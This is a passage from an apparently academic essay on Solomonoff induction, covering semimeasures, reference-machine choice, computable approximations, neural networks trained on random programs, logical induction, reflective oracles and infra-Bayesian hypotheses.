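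Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, since a program that has stopped printing may only have failed to make a prediction. A semimeasure then represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. An agent can judge each option by the measure in that set under which it does worst.

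The choice of reading can change what an agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses between two actions in every round. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the payment and everything after it go missing. A payment in round t counts for $2^{-t}$ of its size. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

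$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst case is that the agent goes on receiving the lowest possible payment. In this environment that is 1, so action 2 pays at least 1 in every round and sometimes 2. Always choosing it is worth 4/3, and it becomes the better option. The two readings give the same values if rewards can't be negative and zero is among them, because the worst continuation then pays nothing, just as death does.

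The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. A program can approximate its values from below for suitable non-negative rewards, but may be unable to do so for the death reading when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an actual chance of death, and suggest that a philosophically justified way of rescaling might be better than both readings.

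Sterkenburg doubts that any interpretation will make semimeasures look like natural candidates for prediction methods, and sees them mainly as a formal necessity, because the class has a universal member only if probability is allowed to go missing. Rescaling restores ordinary probabilities, but the result is only limit-computable, so it is unclear why one shouldn't start from a mixture of all limit-computable measures instead. The interpretation hardly matters for comparing M with a computable agent by log loss, because the regret bound already allows for the missing probability.

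### An ideal that nobody can follow

Sterkenburg concluded in 2026 that there can be no universal prediction method. Someone who gives up on computability could use the mixture of all computable measures, which is simpler than M, learns every computable pattern and has no missing probability. For someone who insists on computability, Putnam's construction rules out a universal method. M is nearly computable and covers slightly more than the computable predictors, so one could defend it as the best compromise. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well say it fails on both computability and coverage. A predictor that is only nearly computable doesn't meet a requirement of computability.

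This seems right about methods, meaning procedures that somebody could carry out. Solomonoff made a different claim for M, that it could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, the study of standards of rationality that no real thinker can fully meet but that people might still approximate. Such a standard needs a definition but doesn't have to be one that anybody can follow.

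M can even be of some use as a standard for particular data. No program can compute M's exact loss on a given sequence, but each program found that prints the sequence raises the lower bound on M's probability for it, and so lowers the upper bound on M's loss. One can therefore sometimes prove that a real predictor did much worse than M would have done, but not in general that it did nearly as well, because an undiscovered short program might mean that M's loss is well below the known bound. Sterkenburg's main objection to using M as a gold standard is that it gives little guidance, since every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made M attractive.

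That objection concerns people who want to build predictors. Here the question is whether a computable agent could hold a hypothesis that M fails to cover, and on that question Putnam's construction favours M. For every computable agent, there is a computable sequence that M learns and the agent never does. No program predicts the sequence built against M much better than a fair coin would, so no computable agent gains a similar advantage over M there.

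## Choosing a reference machine and a computable approximation

Each universal machine has its own version of the predictor M, and no program can compute the predictions of any version. Anyone who wants numbers from the model therefore has to choose a reference machine and then a computable approximation. Each choice has a standard defence, but the philosopher Sven Neth has argued that nobody can use both defences at once.

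### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program written for V once it has a description of V, and this description has some fixed length of c bits. (For two programming languages, it would be an interpreter for one written in the other.) Every program for V therefore has a version for U that is c bits longer, so for every string x,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x).$$

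The same holds with U and V swapped, possibly with a different constant. This result, the invariance theorem, means that the total log loss of an inductor built on U is never more than c bits higher than that of one built on V.

The constant doesn't depend on x, but it depends on the machines and can be arbitrarily large. Take an ordinary universal machine U and any finite string s, such as the results of a million coin tosses. Build a machine V that reads its first input bit, prints s if the bit is 0, and runs U on the rest of the input if it is 1. V is universal, because it can do everything U does with programs one bit longer. But s has a one-bit program on V, while its shortest program on U is almost certainly about a million bits long. The constant for simulating V on U is therefore about a million bits.

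A machine like this can also make strange predictions. Suppose V's one-bit program prints a hundred 1s followed by 0s forever, and suppose $M_U$ gives a run of 1s a probability of $2^{-10}$, whether the run has 100 ones or 101. After a hundred 1s, the inductor on U is almost sure of another 1, but the one on V gives it a probability of 1/1,025. If another 1 does come, their losses are:

| Machine | Bits lost on the first hundred 1s | Bits lost on the next 1 | Total |
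|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| V | 1 | 10 | 11 |

V's inductor makes one very bad prediction but ends up only one bit behind, because it had gained nine bits earlier. The data have now ruled out its one-bit program, so the two inductors make identical predictions from here on.

Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle of this kind in 1955. Every emerald people have examined is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if someone has already examined it and blue otherwise. The green pattern is simpler than the grue pattern on U and more complex on V.

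### Agreement in the long run

The invariance theorem implies that the total losses of the two inductors differ by at most a constant. On data from a computable source, the predictions of both also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. Neither result gives a time by which the predictions will be close, and the constant may be larger than the length of the data.

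Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. Once two machines are fixed, the difference between the complexities they assign to a string, divided by its length, shrinks to zero as the string grows. But if the string is fixed first, the difference can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of machines. Any two universal mixtures also have some sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, though the set of these sequences has probability zero under any computable source.

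The order in which we choose the machine and the agent also matters when we compare M with the agent. If we choose the agent first, we can pick a machine that gives its program a one-bit codeword, and M on that machine will never fall more than one bit behind the agent. If we choose the machine first, we can pick an agent whose shortest program on that machine is enormous. M does about as well as every computable agent in both cases, but the allowed gap could be one bit or a billion bits.

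Allowing only simple or natural machines would require a measure of simplicity for machines, but complexity as defined here is always relative to some machine. Sterkenburg allows that there may be a good independent argument for one machine, but notes that it would have to go beyond the theory's own justification, the reliability of M, which applies equally to all universal machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a method that gives weights to different universal machines and updates each weight according to how probable the data are under that machine's prior, so the data can favour some machines over others. But a weighted average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture on some further machine, so the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of starting weights.

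### Capping length and running time

The usual approximation puts limits on the infinite quantities in M. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, allow only programs of at most L bits, stop each one after s steps, and ignore any output beyond n symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) \;=\; \sum_{\substack{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L\\ U^s(p)=x*}} 2^{-\ell(p)} \qquad \text{for } \ell(x)\le n.$$

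Here $U^s(p)$ is what U has printed after s steps of running p. A program can compute this sum, and the sum approaches M(x) as all three limits grow.

Here is a toy machine with six programs. The data so far are 110, and the caps are 4 bits and 1,000 steps.

| Program | Output | Weight before | Share after 110, no caps | Share after 110, with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1s forever | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
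| 10 | 11001100…, after a million silent steps | 1/4 | 8/15 | too slow |
| 110 | 110110… | 1/8 | 4/15 | 2/3 |
| 1110 | 11, then 0s forever | 1/16 | 2/15 | 1/3 |
| 11110 | 1101, then 0s forever | 1/32 | 1/15 | too long |
| 11111 | nothing, ever | 1/32 | 0 | too long |

Without the step and length limits, the next bit is a 1 with probability 4/15 + 1/15 = 1/3. With them, the probability is 2/3, so the limited version favours a 1 when the ideal favours a 0. Raising the step limit to two million includes the slow program and lowers the probability to 2/7. Raising the length limit as well returns it to 1/3.

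Someone who sees only the capped answer of 2/3 cannot tell that a slow program outweighs the two surviving programs combined. A stable answer is weak evidence of accuracy, because the user could double the step limit nine times, from 1,000 to 512,000, without changing the prediction, and the tenth doubling would overturn it. There is no general way to determine how far a capped prediction is from the ideal.

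Fixed caps can also leave no program that fits the data. If the data continue with 1 and then 0, for example, the prediction becomes zero divided by zero. A usable version needs a fallback, such as a fair coin with a small weight. It could also raise its caps as the data grow. But if the rule for raising them is computable, so is the whole predictor, and Putnam's diagonal proof shows that it still never learns some computable sequence.

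The regret bound holds up better, since its proof works for any list of predictors with positive weights. A capped mixture with a fallback never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind any predictor that stays within the mixture's caps. This may be enough for someone who only wants to do as well as a particular set of predictors. However, the guarantee no longer covers programs that nobody has thought of or has time to run.

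A complete search is still infeasible, because there are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ bit strings of up to 100 bits. Other approximations avoid such a search. The Speed Prior gives slow programs less weight instead of cutting them off, and Context Tree Weighting mixes a much smaller family of predictors whose full sum can be computed quickly.

### Neth's dilemma

All versions of M converge on data from a computable source, which is the usual reply to the worry that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The reply to the worry that M is uncomputable is that it can be approximated. Neth argues that the convergence result does not hold for the approximations, so anyone who gives the second reply can no longer rely on the first.

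Suppose two people approximate M on different machines with the same caps, and both use a fair coin as a fallback. Some program within the caps on the first machine prints the binary digits of π, but no program within the caps on the second does. When shown these digits, the first person soon becomes almost certain of each next digit, while the second keeps giving it probability 1/2 no matter how many digits they see. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that shows this kind of disagreement can happen more generally. If one probability measure gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

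Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would therefore mean agreeing in advance that certain computable sequences won't happen, which is the sort of assumption Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. So the choice of machine may matter forever unless we use Solomonoff's exact method, which nobody can compute.

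The approximation can be defended as a tool for working out roughly what the reasoner's prior implies, rather than as the prior itself. Someone who uses 3.14 in a calculation doesn't believe that π is 3.14. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if a reasoner could have an uncomputable prior, but doubts that any physical agent could. The comparison with π is also flawed, because we know that 3.14 is off by less than 0.002, while a user of a capped mixture has no such error bound.

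A more promising reply is that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. For example, they can follow it by adding any pattern that their current mixture misses. Giving a new program a weight of $2^{-20}$, taken evenly from the others, loses at most about a millionth of a bit in total, and the number of bits it saves grows without limit if the pattern continues. Two people who disagree, as in the example about π, can similarly average their predictors with equal weights, and the result never falls more than one bit behind either of them. No program can do this for every pair in advance, but people can do it whenever they notice that they disagree.

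Sterkenburg thinks that advice of this kind amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly needs so much mathematics. The advice doesn't help us choose which of the infinitely many versions of M to aim for, or tell which of two approximations will do better in the near future. I find this objection hard to answer on practical grounds, because when computing time is short, each added program leaves less time for the others.

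Neth adds that the dilemma does not threaten subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions. It also does little to weaken M as a model of what computable agents can predict. That use requires a regret bound against every program on whichever machine one chooses, and one can prove the bound without running M.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

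Grau-Moya and colleagues ran many programs in advance and trained a neural network on their outputs, instead of running all the programs for each prediction. If the training sequences come from random programs, the fraction that begin with x approaches the capped prior's probability for x as the sample grows. A network that minimises log loss on enough of these sequences would then make the same predictions as the rescaled capped prior. This assumes that the network can represent that prior and that training finds it, which the paper calls unrealistic.

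"Learning Universal Predictors" defines a small programming language with seven instructions and runs each random program for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. It trains five kinds of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the design behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Each network trains on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

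The clearest result comes from a simpler data source, in which each bit's probability depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. Context Tree Weighting predicts this data optimally, so it provides an exact standard for comparison. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched it, which is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something that behaves like a Bayesian mixture.

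Nobody can compute the ideal loss on the outputs of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on it, based on the length of the program behind each sequence after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a loss below this bound, which is impressive because they hadn't seen the programs. But the ideal loss is also below the bound, by an unknown amount, so we can't tell from this result how close the networks came to it. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

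Two further tests were less encouraging. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* attributes the Transformers' failure to the way they encode positions in a sequence, citing *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a follow-up by the same group (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026). Training Transformers on program outputs also increased their accuracy only slightly on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. By Putnam's argument, no network can share it fully, because a trained network is a program.

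### Small average errors

The follow-up left open what happens when training is imperfect, as it always is. Li and Teng (2026) address this question in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They assume that, on data drawn from the ideal mixture, the learned predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. They then ask how far the predictor's probabilities can be from the true ones in a single environment, meaning one particular source of data.

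Suppose η is a thousandth of a bit and the environment has a weight of $2^{-20}$. The ideal mixture's expected total squared error (counting both symbols) is at most about 14. Li and Teng's bound for the learned predictor is about 1,170, because it includes η divided by the weight. Averaged over environments by weight, however, the learned predictor's extra error is less than 0.001.

Their construction shows how both can be true. Suppose an opening run of data has probability $2^{-20}$ under the ideal mixture, and the learned predictor copies the ideal everywhere except that after this opening it assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome for the next 1,048 rounds. Each of those rounds adds at most one bit of extra loss, and the opening occurs about once in a million times, so the average extra loss stays below a thousandth of a bit. But in an environment that always starts with that opening,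 the predictor always assigns 1/2 for those 1,048 rounds. Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture there are infinitely many environments in which the extra loss can be of this order, η times $2^{K(\mu)}$.

So a predictor can have a low average loss and still predict very badly in rare environments. One remedy is to add more of these environments to the training data. If a family of environments makes up a tenth of the data, the term due to imperfect training is at most on the order of 10η on average over that family, however little weight the family had before.

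The same theorem connects the two choices in this section. Suppose the training data come from random programs on one universal machine, and the tests come from another whose complexities differ by at most c bits. With a perfect mixture, the switch adds error on the order of c. An imperfect mixture adds a further term on the order of $4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ is the training error. If c is 10, that multiplies the training error by about a million. This is an upper bound and the actual increase may be much smaller, but the invariance theorem is much less reassuring when the mixture is only approximate.

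### Are language models approximate inductors?

Several researchers have compared Solomonoff induction with networks that were not trained on random programs. Young and Witbrock's *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explores the hypothesis that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other existing methods. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* summarises 2025 work by Wan and Mei, who found that language models improve more from further training on examples they had predicted badly than on ones they had predicted well. That fits Bayesian learning, but it also fits almost any other kind, since a learner has little to gain from an example it already predicts well.

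In a study that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of untrained networks at random and recorded which function each network computed. The functions took a list of bits and returned one bit. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a complexity measure based on a standard compression algorithm. The pattern hardly changed when they drew the parameters from a different distribution. They suggested that this bias towards simple functions helps explain why trained networks do well on new data, and noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction.

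*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. Compressing data by exploiting its statistical regularities is different from finding the program behind it. For example, ordinary compression software can't shorten the binary digits of π, but a short program can print them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) is more moderate. It finds no general mathematical equivalence between Transformers and Solomonoff induction, and notes that the convergence theorem doesn't automatically carry over, but it still treats combining explanations according to the evidence as a useful starting point.

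Sterkenburg has a more basic objection, which is that every computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine. To see how, take Laplace's rule of succession. Build a universal machine that uses Laplace's rule to turn random input into output if the first bit is 0, and that does anything else only after reading a 1 followed by a million 0s. With a length cap of a million bits, nothing but Laplace's rule ever prints anything. So on this machine Laplace's rule is what one gets by capping M, even though it can't learn to predict 010101…

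The objection seems decisive against the general claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. It has less force against the experiments with random programs, because the researchers chose the machine and the caps before training and can therefore measure which of two networks is closer to the target for that machine. That leaves the question of why anyone should want a network to be close to that particular target. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that random programs needn't give much probability to tasks that matter to humans, whereas text written by people does.

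### Does simplicity do any work?

Supporters often present Solomonoff induction as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. M gives more probability to data with short programs, and it predicts well, but Sterkenburg doubts that it predicts well because it favors short programs. The proofs of the regret bound and the convergence theorem use dominance, which requires only that every predictor on the list has some positive weight.

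The fair coin in the definition of M is optional. Sterkenburg and, independently, Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a universal machine fed random bits from many other computable sources still gives a universal mixture. The source must give every finite input a positive probability and every individual infinite input a probability of zero. A coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten meets both conditions. Ten 1s in a row then have a probability of 0.35 and two 0s have a probability of 0.01, so a ten-bit program can outweigh a two-bit one. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this freedom to change how they sampled programs, and got 137 times as many interesting ones.

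Someone choosing the weights can favor long programs only up to a point. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a weight above 0.001, and only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive number. All sufficiently long programs must therefore have tiny weights. This is a very weak form of Occam's razor, because they can still rank the first billion programs in any order, including from longest to shortest.

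Advice to favour simple data is of little use until someone specifies which code to use, because every predictor favours data that is simple under some code. Any assignment of probabilities corresponds to a code in which probable sequences have short descriptions. For example, someone who thinks 0110100 is the most likely outcome can use a code that gives it the shortest description.

Weighting programs by their length makes the constants in the regret bound small for simple patterns, meaning those with short programs on the chosen machine. This matters a great deal for a reasoner with limited data, and it may well be why the approach seems so sensible. But it helps only if the patterns in the data tend to have short programs on that machine, which is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg advises people who build learning systems to think hard about which such assumptions their methods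 make, and for what data they are suitable.

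## Modelling agents that reason about mathematics and about a world containing them

A real agent can be unsure of something it already has the means to work out. Hardly anyone knows whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but a short program can compute it. M has no uncertainty of this kind, because its definition depends on what each program prints when it runs forever.

The laws of probability also rule out this uncertainty. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

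An agent that runs out of time is still a program, so the regret bound applies to its forecasts. But M does not specify what to believe about a calculation before it finishes.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Proofs arrive slowly; on day n, for example, the agent might know every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. It then publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence.

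A trader is a rule that takes the date n and all the prices so far and places orders, such as buying three shares of one sentence and selling two of another. A trader is efficient if a program can run it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader may hold shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. These shares are valued under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all these assignments, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains can grow without limit. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's possible loss never exceeds $4.50, and by day 100 it is $50 ahead.

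An agent is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. The criterion is related to an old argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The criterion is weaker because it covers only efficient betting strategies and allows a trader to make a limited profit.

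Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true, so traders buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they sell it. A trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would trade at every price. A continuous trader's order passes through zero between buying and selling, so the market can settle at the price where that happens.

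### Learning a pattern before anyone can check it

A computable method for pricing sentences can be trivial. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* points out that a program could assign 1 to everything proved so far, 0 to everything refuted, and 1/2 to the rest. A logical inductor has to do better, because efficient traders would exploit such prices.

A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers all its inputs. Running it on the input n proves the claim for that n. If this takes one day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third, the checking falls further and further behind. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth claim on day n still tends to 1. If the price kept dropping to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share in a claim at a dip, wait for the proof, then buy again at a later dip. It would make ten cents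 each time without ever having more than a dollar at stake.

The prices also come to reflect relations between claims. When n is large, the day-n prices of "the output for n is 0", "the output for n is 1" and "the output for n is 2" add up to nearly 1, even if nothing indicates which claim is true.

When a sequence of sentences has no pattern to exploit, their prices approach the fraction of them that are true. Let the nth sentence be "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. If no efficient method can pick out places where 7s are more common or rarer than usual, the day-n price tends to 10%. Each sentence's price later goes to 0 or 1, once there has been time to calculate the digit.

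Reasonable prices can still look badly calibrated for a while. If a billion consecutive sentences are each true exactly when the same distant digit is even, 50% is a sensible price for each, but they will all turn out true or all turn out false.

### Beating the mixture in the limit

Logical induction can also predict data. Add to the language a list of symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms don't mention, and read $b_n$ as "the nth bit of the data is 1". The price of every sentence converges as the days go by, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. Write $P_\infty(x)$ for the limiting price of the sentence that describes the data x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant C and every finite sequence x,

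$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\,M(x).$$

So a predictor that used the limiting prices would never fall more than a fixed number of bits behind M, but M can fall arbitrarily far behind that predictor.

The difference comes from sequences whose nth bit records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. The limiting prices give some fixed positive probability to the bits agreeing with all the axioms and their consequences, however many bits one checks. M cannot do the same, because a universal machine fed with coin tosses would then have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, and no program has such a chance.

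Nobody ever has the limiting prices, though they resemble the richer prior that Dai and Demski were looking for. They are only limit-computable, like the priors over sentences that Mercier and colleagues considered useless for finite beings. An agent that predicts the nth bit from the prices it has on day n is running a program, so it can beat M by at most a constant, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it never learns. Logical induction improves on those priors over sentences because it also has guarantees about the prices on each day.

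Unfortunately, these guarantees put no useful limit on how long an agent takes to learn. The price of the nth claim about the slow program eventually stays above 99 cents, but the theorem doesn't limit how late this begins. A market can still meet the criterion after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so an agent could price every sentence at zero for the first million years and still be a logical inductor. M's regret bound is more informative because the length of a program limits the total loss in advance, although it doesn't show when the loss will happen.

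Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses its computing time inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. I treat the algorithm as evidence that a computable agent can have sensible opinions about the results of calculations it hasn't finished, but not as a description of how any agent forms them.

### A world with the inductor in it

The other assumption to drop is that the predictor is separate from the world it predicts. Suppose a Solomonoff inductor is in a room with a lamp, and every minute the lamp switches to whichever state, on or off, the inductor considers less likely. The lamp's behaviour is the contradicting sequence from Dai's guessing game, so no program can reproduce it. A world containing both the lamp and the inductor is therefore not computable, and the inductor has no exact hypothesis for it. The inductor can't use M as that hypothesis,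 because the lamp depends on M's next-step probabilities, which are harder to compute than anything in the mixture.

The convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply in that room, although the regret bound does, as in the guessing game.

Two agents that try to predict each other have the same problem, even with unlimited computing time. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, both run forever. No cleverer method of prediction would help, because if the first player were going to choose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, and then the first would foresee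 that and choose tails too.

Halting oracles don't solve the problem, because a player with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program but cannot, in general, predict another player that also has one.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The aim is to find a class of strategies that contains each player's best response when the players consider every strategy in the class possible. Some small classes meet this condition. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each gains in the short run by defecting. It consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who is unsure which of these the opponent is using does best with another strategy from the class. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move,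 is added to the class, the best response may lie outside it.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T output 1 with a probability above p?" The machine may toss coins, and it may also put questions to the same oracle. If the true probability is above p, the oracle must answer yes, and if it is below p, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (Some machines may run forever without any output. The oracle then shares out the missing probability between 0 and 1, and uses the same division whenever the question comes up.)

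The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own output is 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. When q is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered yes. When q is above 1/2, it should always have answered no. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and then both the oracle's answer and the machine's output are coin tosses. The continuous traders in the market serve the same purpose, since they also replace a sharp switch with a gradual response that has a balance point.

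In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and b the probability that the second does. The first player asks the oracle whether b is above 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second player asks whether a is above 1/2, and chooses tails if the answer is yes. Suppose a were 0.6. The oracle would have to answer yes to the second player, who would always choose tails. It would then have to answer no to the first player, who would never choose heads, so a would be 0. Similar reasoning rules out every pair of values except a = b = 1/2, where both probabilities are exactly at the threshold and the oracle may answer at random.

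This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players built like this always reach a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and choices. The randomness in their choices comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

Some games have several equilibria, each corresponding to some reflective oracle, so the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach. Two players with different oracles could therefore still fail to predict each other.

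Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Reflective oracles would be of little interest here if they were all as far from computable as the stronger oracles in Sterkenburg's hierarchy. The proof uses a search that runs in stages. At stage k, the search fills in a table of answers to the first k questions on a list, using only probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. A program can check the table for contradictions by running each machine for k steps. If the table passes, the search extends it to one more question and finer probabilities. If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many tables, and a reflective oracle exists, so the search goes back to each stage only finitely often and its answers settle.

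A reflective oracle can't replace a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, without querying for that answer, and then do the opposite with certainty.

Leike and colleagues next build a mixture of all machines that have access to a reflective oracle. This class of machines covers every computable measure. Unlike M's class, it also contains the mixture's own next-step probabilities and an agent that uses them to choose its best actions. A world containing this agent can therefore be one of the agent's own hypotheses. A lamp that used the same oracle to contradict the mixture would be in the same position as the self-contradicting machine, and would end up switching at random.

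Putnam's argument still applies to this mixture, as it does to every limit-computable predictor, but nothing inside the class can carry it out.

### Learning to play against equals

An agent whose hypotheses include the true one can still choose badly. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring a reward of zero forever, so neither changes its routine.

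Thompson sampling solves this by adding randomness to the choice of hypothesis. An agent draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that a given agent is within any chosen margin of its best response tends to 1 in any computable game.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case where players know the rules of a repeated game but not one another's strategies, and they supply a proof. Each player predicts the others using a mixture over every strategy that a machine with the reflective oracle can follow, and makes its best response. Their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

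This result is surprising in matching pennies, because a player who maximises expected winnings never needs to randomise. However, a deterministic best response may lie outside the class of strategies. The best responses inside the class use the oracle to break ties, and its answers in those cases may be random. The strategies are limit-computable, but the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

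Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an underappreciated way to place AIXI inside its environment. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can compute the conditional probabilities of its actions and perceptions directly. It then makes little difference whether the agent predicts its own actions or treats them as input, though this matters a great deal for an agent that uses M. One can also stop the oracle version's algorithm at any time and take its current answer. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself, unless one accepts slightly suboptimal actions.

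*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the idea to agents that predict their own future actions along with everything else. Such an agent is guaranteed to learn to predict itself only if the strategies it considers include its own. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent itself instead of an opponent. The paper solves it with reflective oracles and with a variant the paper introduces, the reflective universal inductor.

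### Hypotheses that leave something out

A reflective oracle makes the hypotheses rich enough to include the agent's world. Another approach is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set S of probability measures instead of a single one. The agent values each course of action π by its lowest expected payoff over the set:

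$$V(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in S}\; \mathbf{E}_\mu[\text{payoff of } \pi].$$

The infra-Bayesian hypothesis for the signal in which the second bit of each pair repeats the first is the set of all measures under which the repetition is certain. This set doesn't constrain the probabilities of the first bits, whereas the short program for the same signal had to assign them some probability and used 1/2.

The two hypotheses lead to different bets. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the first bit of the next pair is a 1. An agent using the program expects to gain ten cents and buys it. The infra-Bayesian declines, because under some measures in the set the bit is certain to be 0. It also declines a 40-cent ticket on 0. But it buys the two tickets together, since they cost 80 cents and one of them always pays a dollar. Either agent would pay up to a dollar for a ticket on the second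 bit matching the first.

This approach suits a world that is too large to model or that contains other agents. Suppose a player of matching pennies assumes only that the opponent can't foresee coin tosses. A player who chooses heads with probability h wins against the worst possible opponent with probability h or 1 − h, whichever is smaller, so the best choice is h = 1/2. The player reaches the equilibrium without an oracle or any model of the opponent, but still wins only half the rounds against someone who always chooses heads. To do better, the player also needs narrower hypotheses, with weights that evidence can change.

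Updating each measure in a set separately can make an agent pay to avoid information. Let F be a fair coin toss and U a bit about which the agent knows nothing. A ticket that pays a dollar if F is 1 costs 40 cents, so buying it has an expected gain of ten cents. Suppose the agent then learns that F and U are equal. Under a measure that made U certain to be 1, F is now certain to be 1, and under a measure that made U certain to be 0, F is now certain to be 0. The probability that F is 1 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent no longer wants the ticket. It would also have stopped wanting the ticket if it had learned that F and U differed, so it would pay not to learn whether they are equal.

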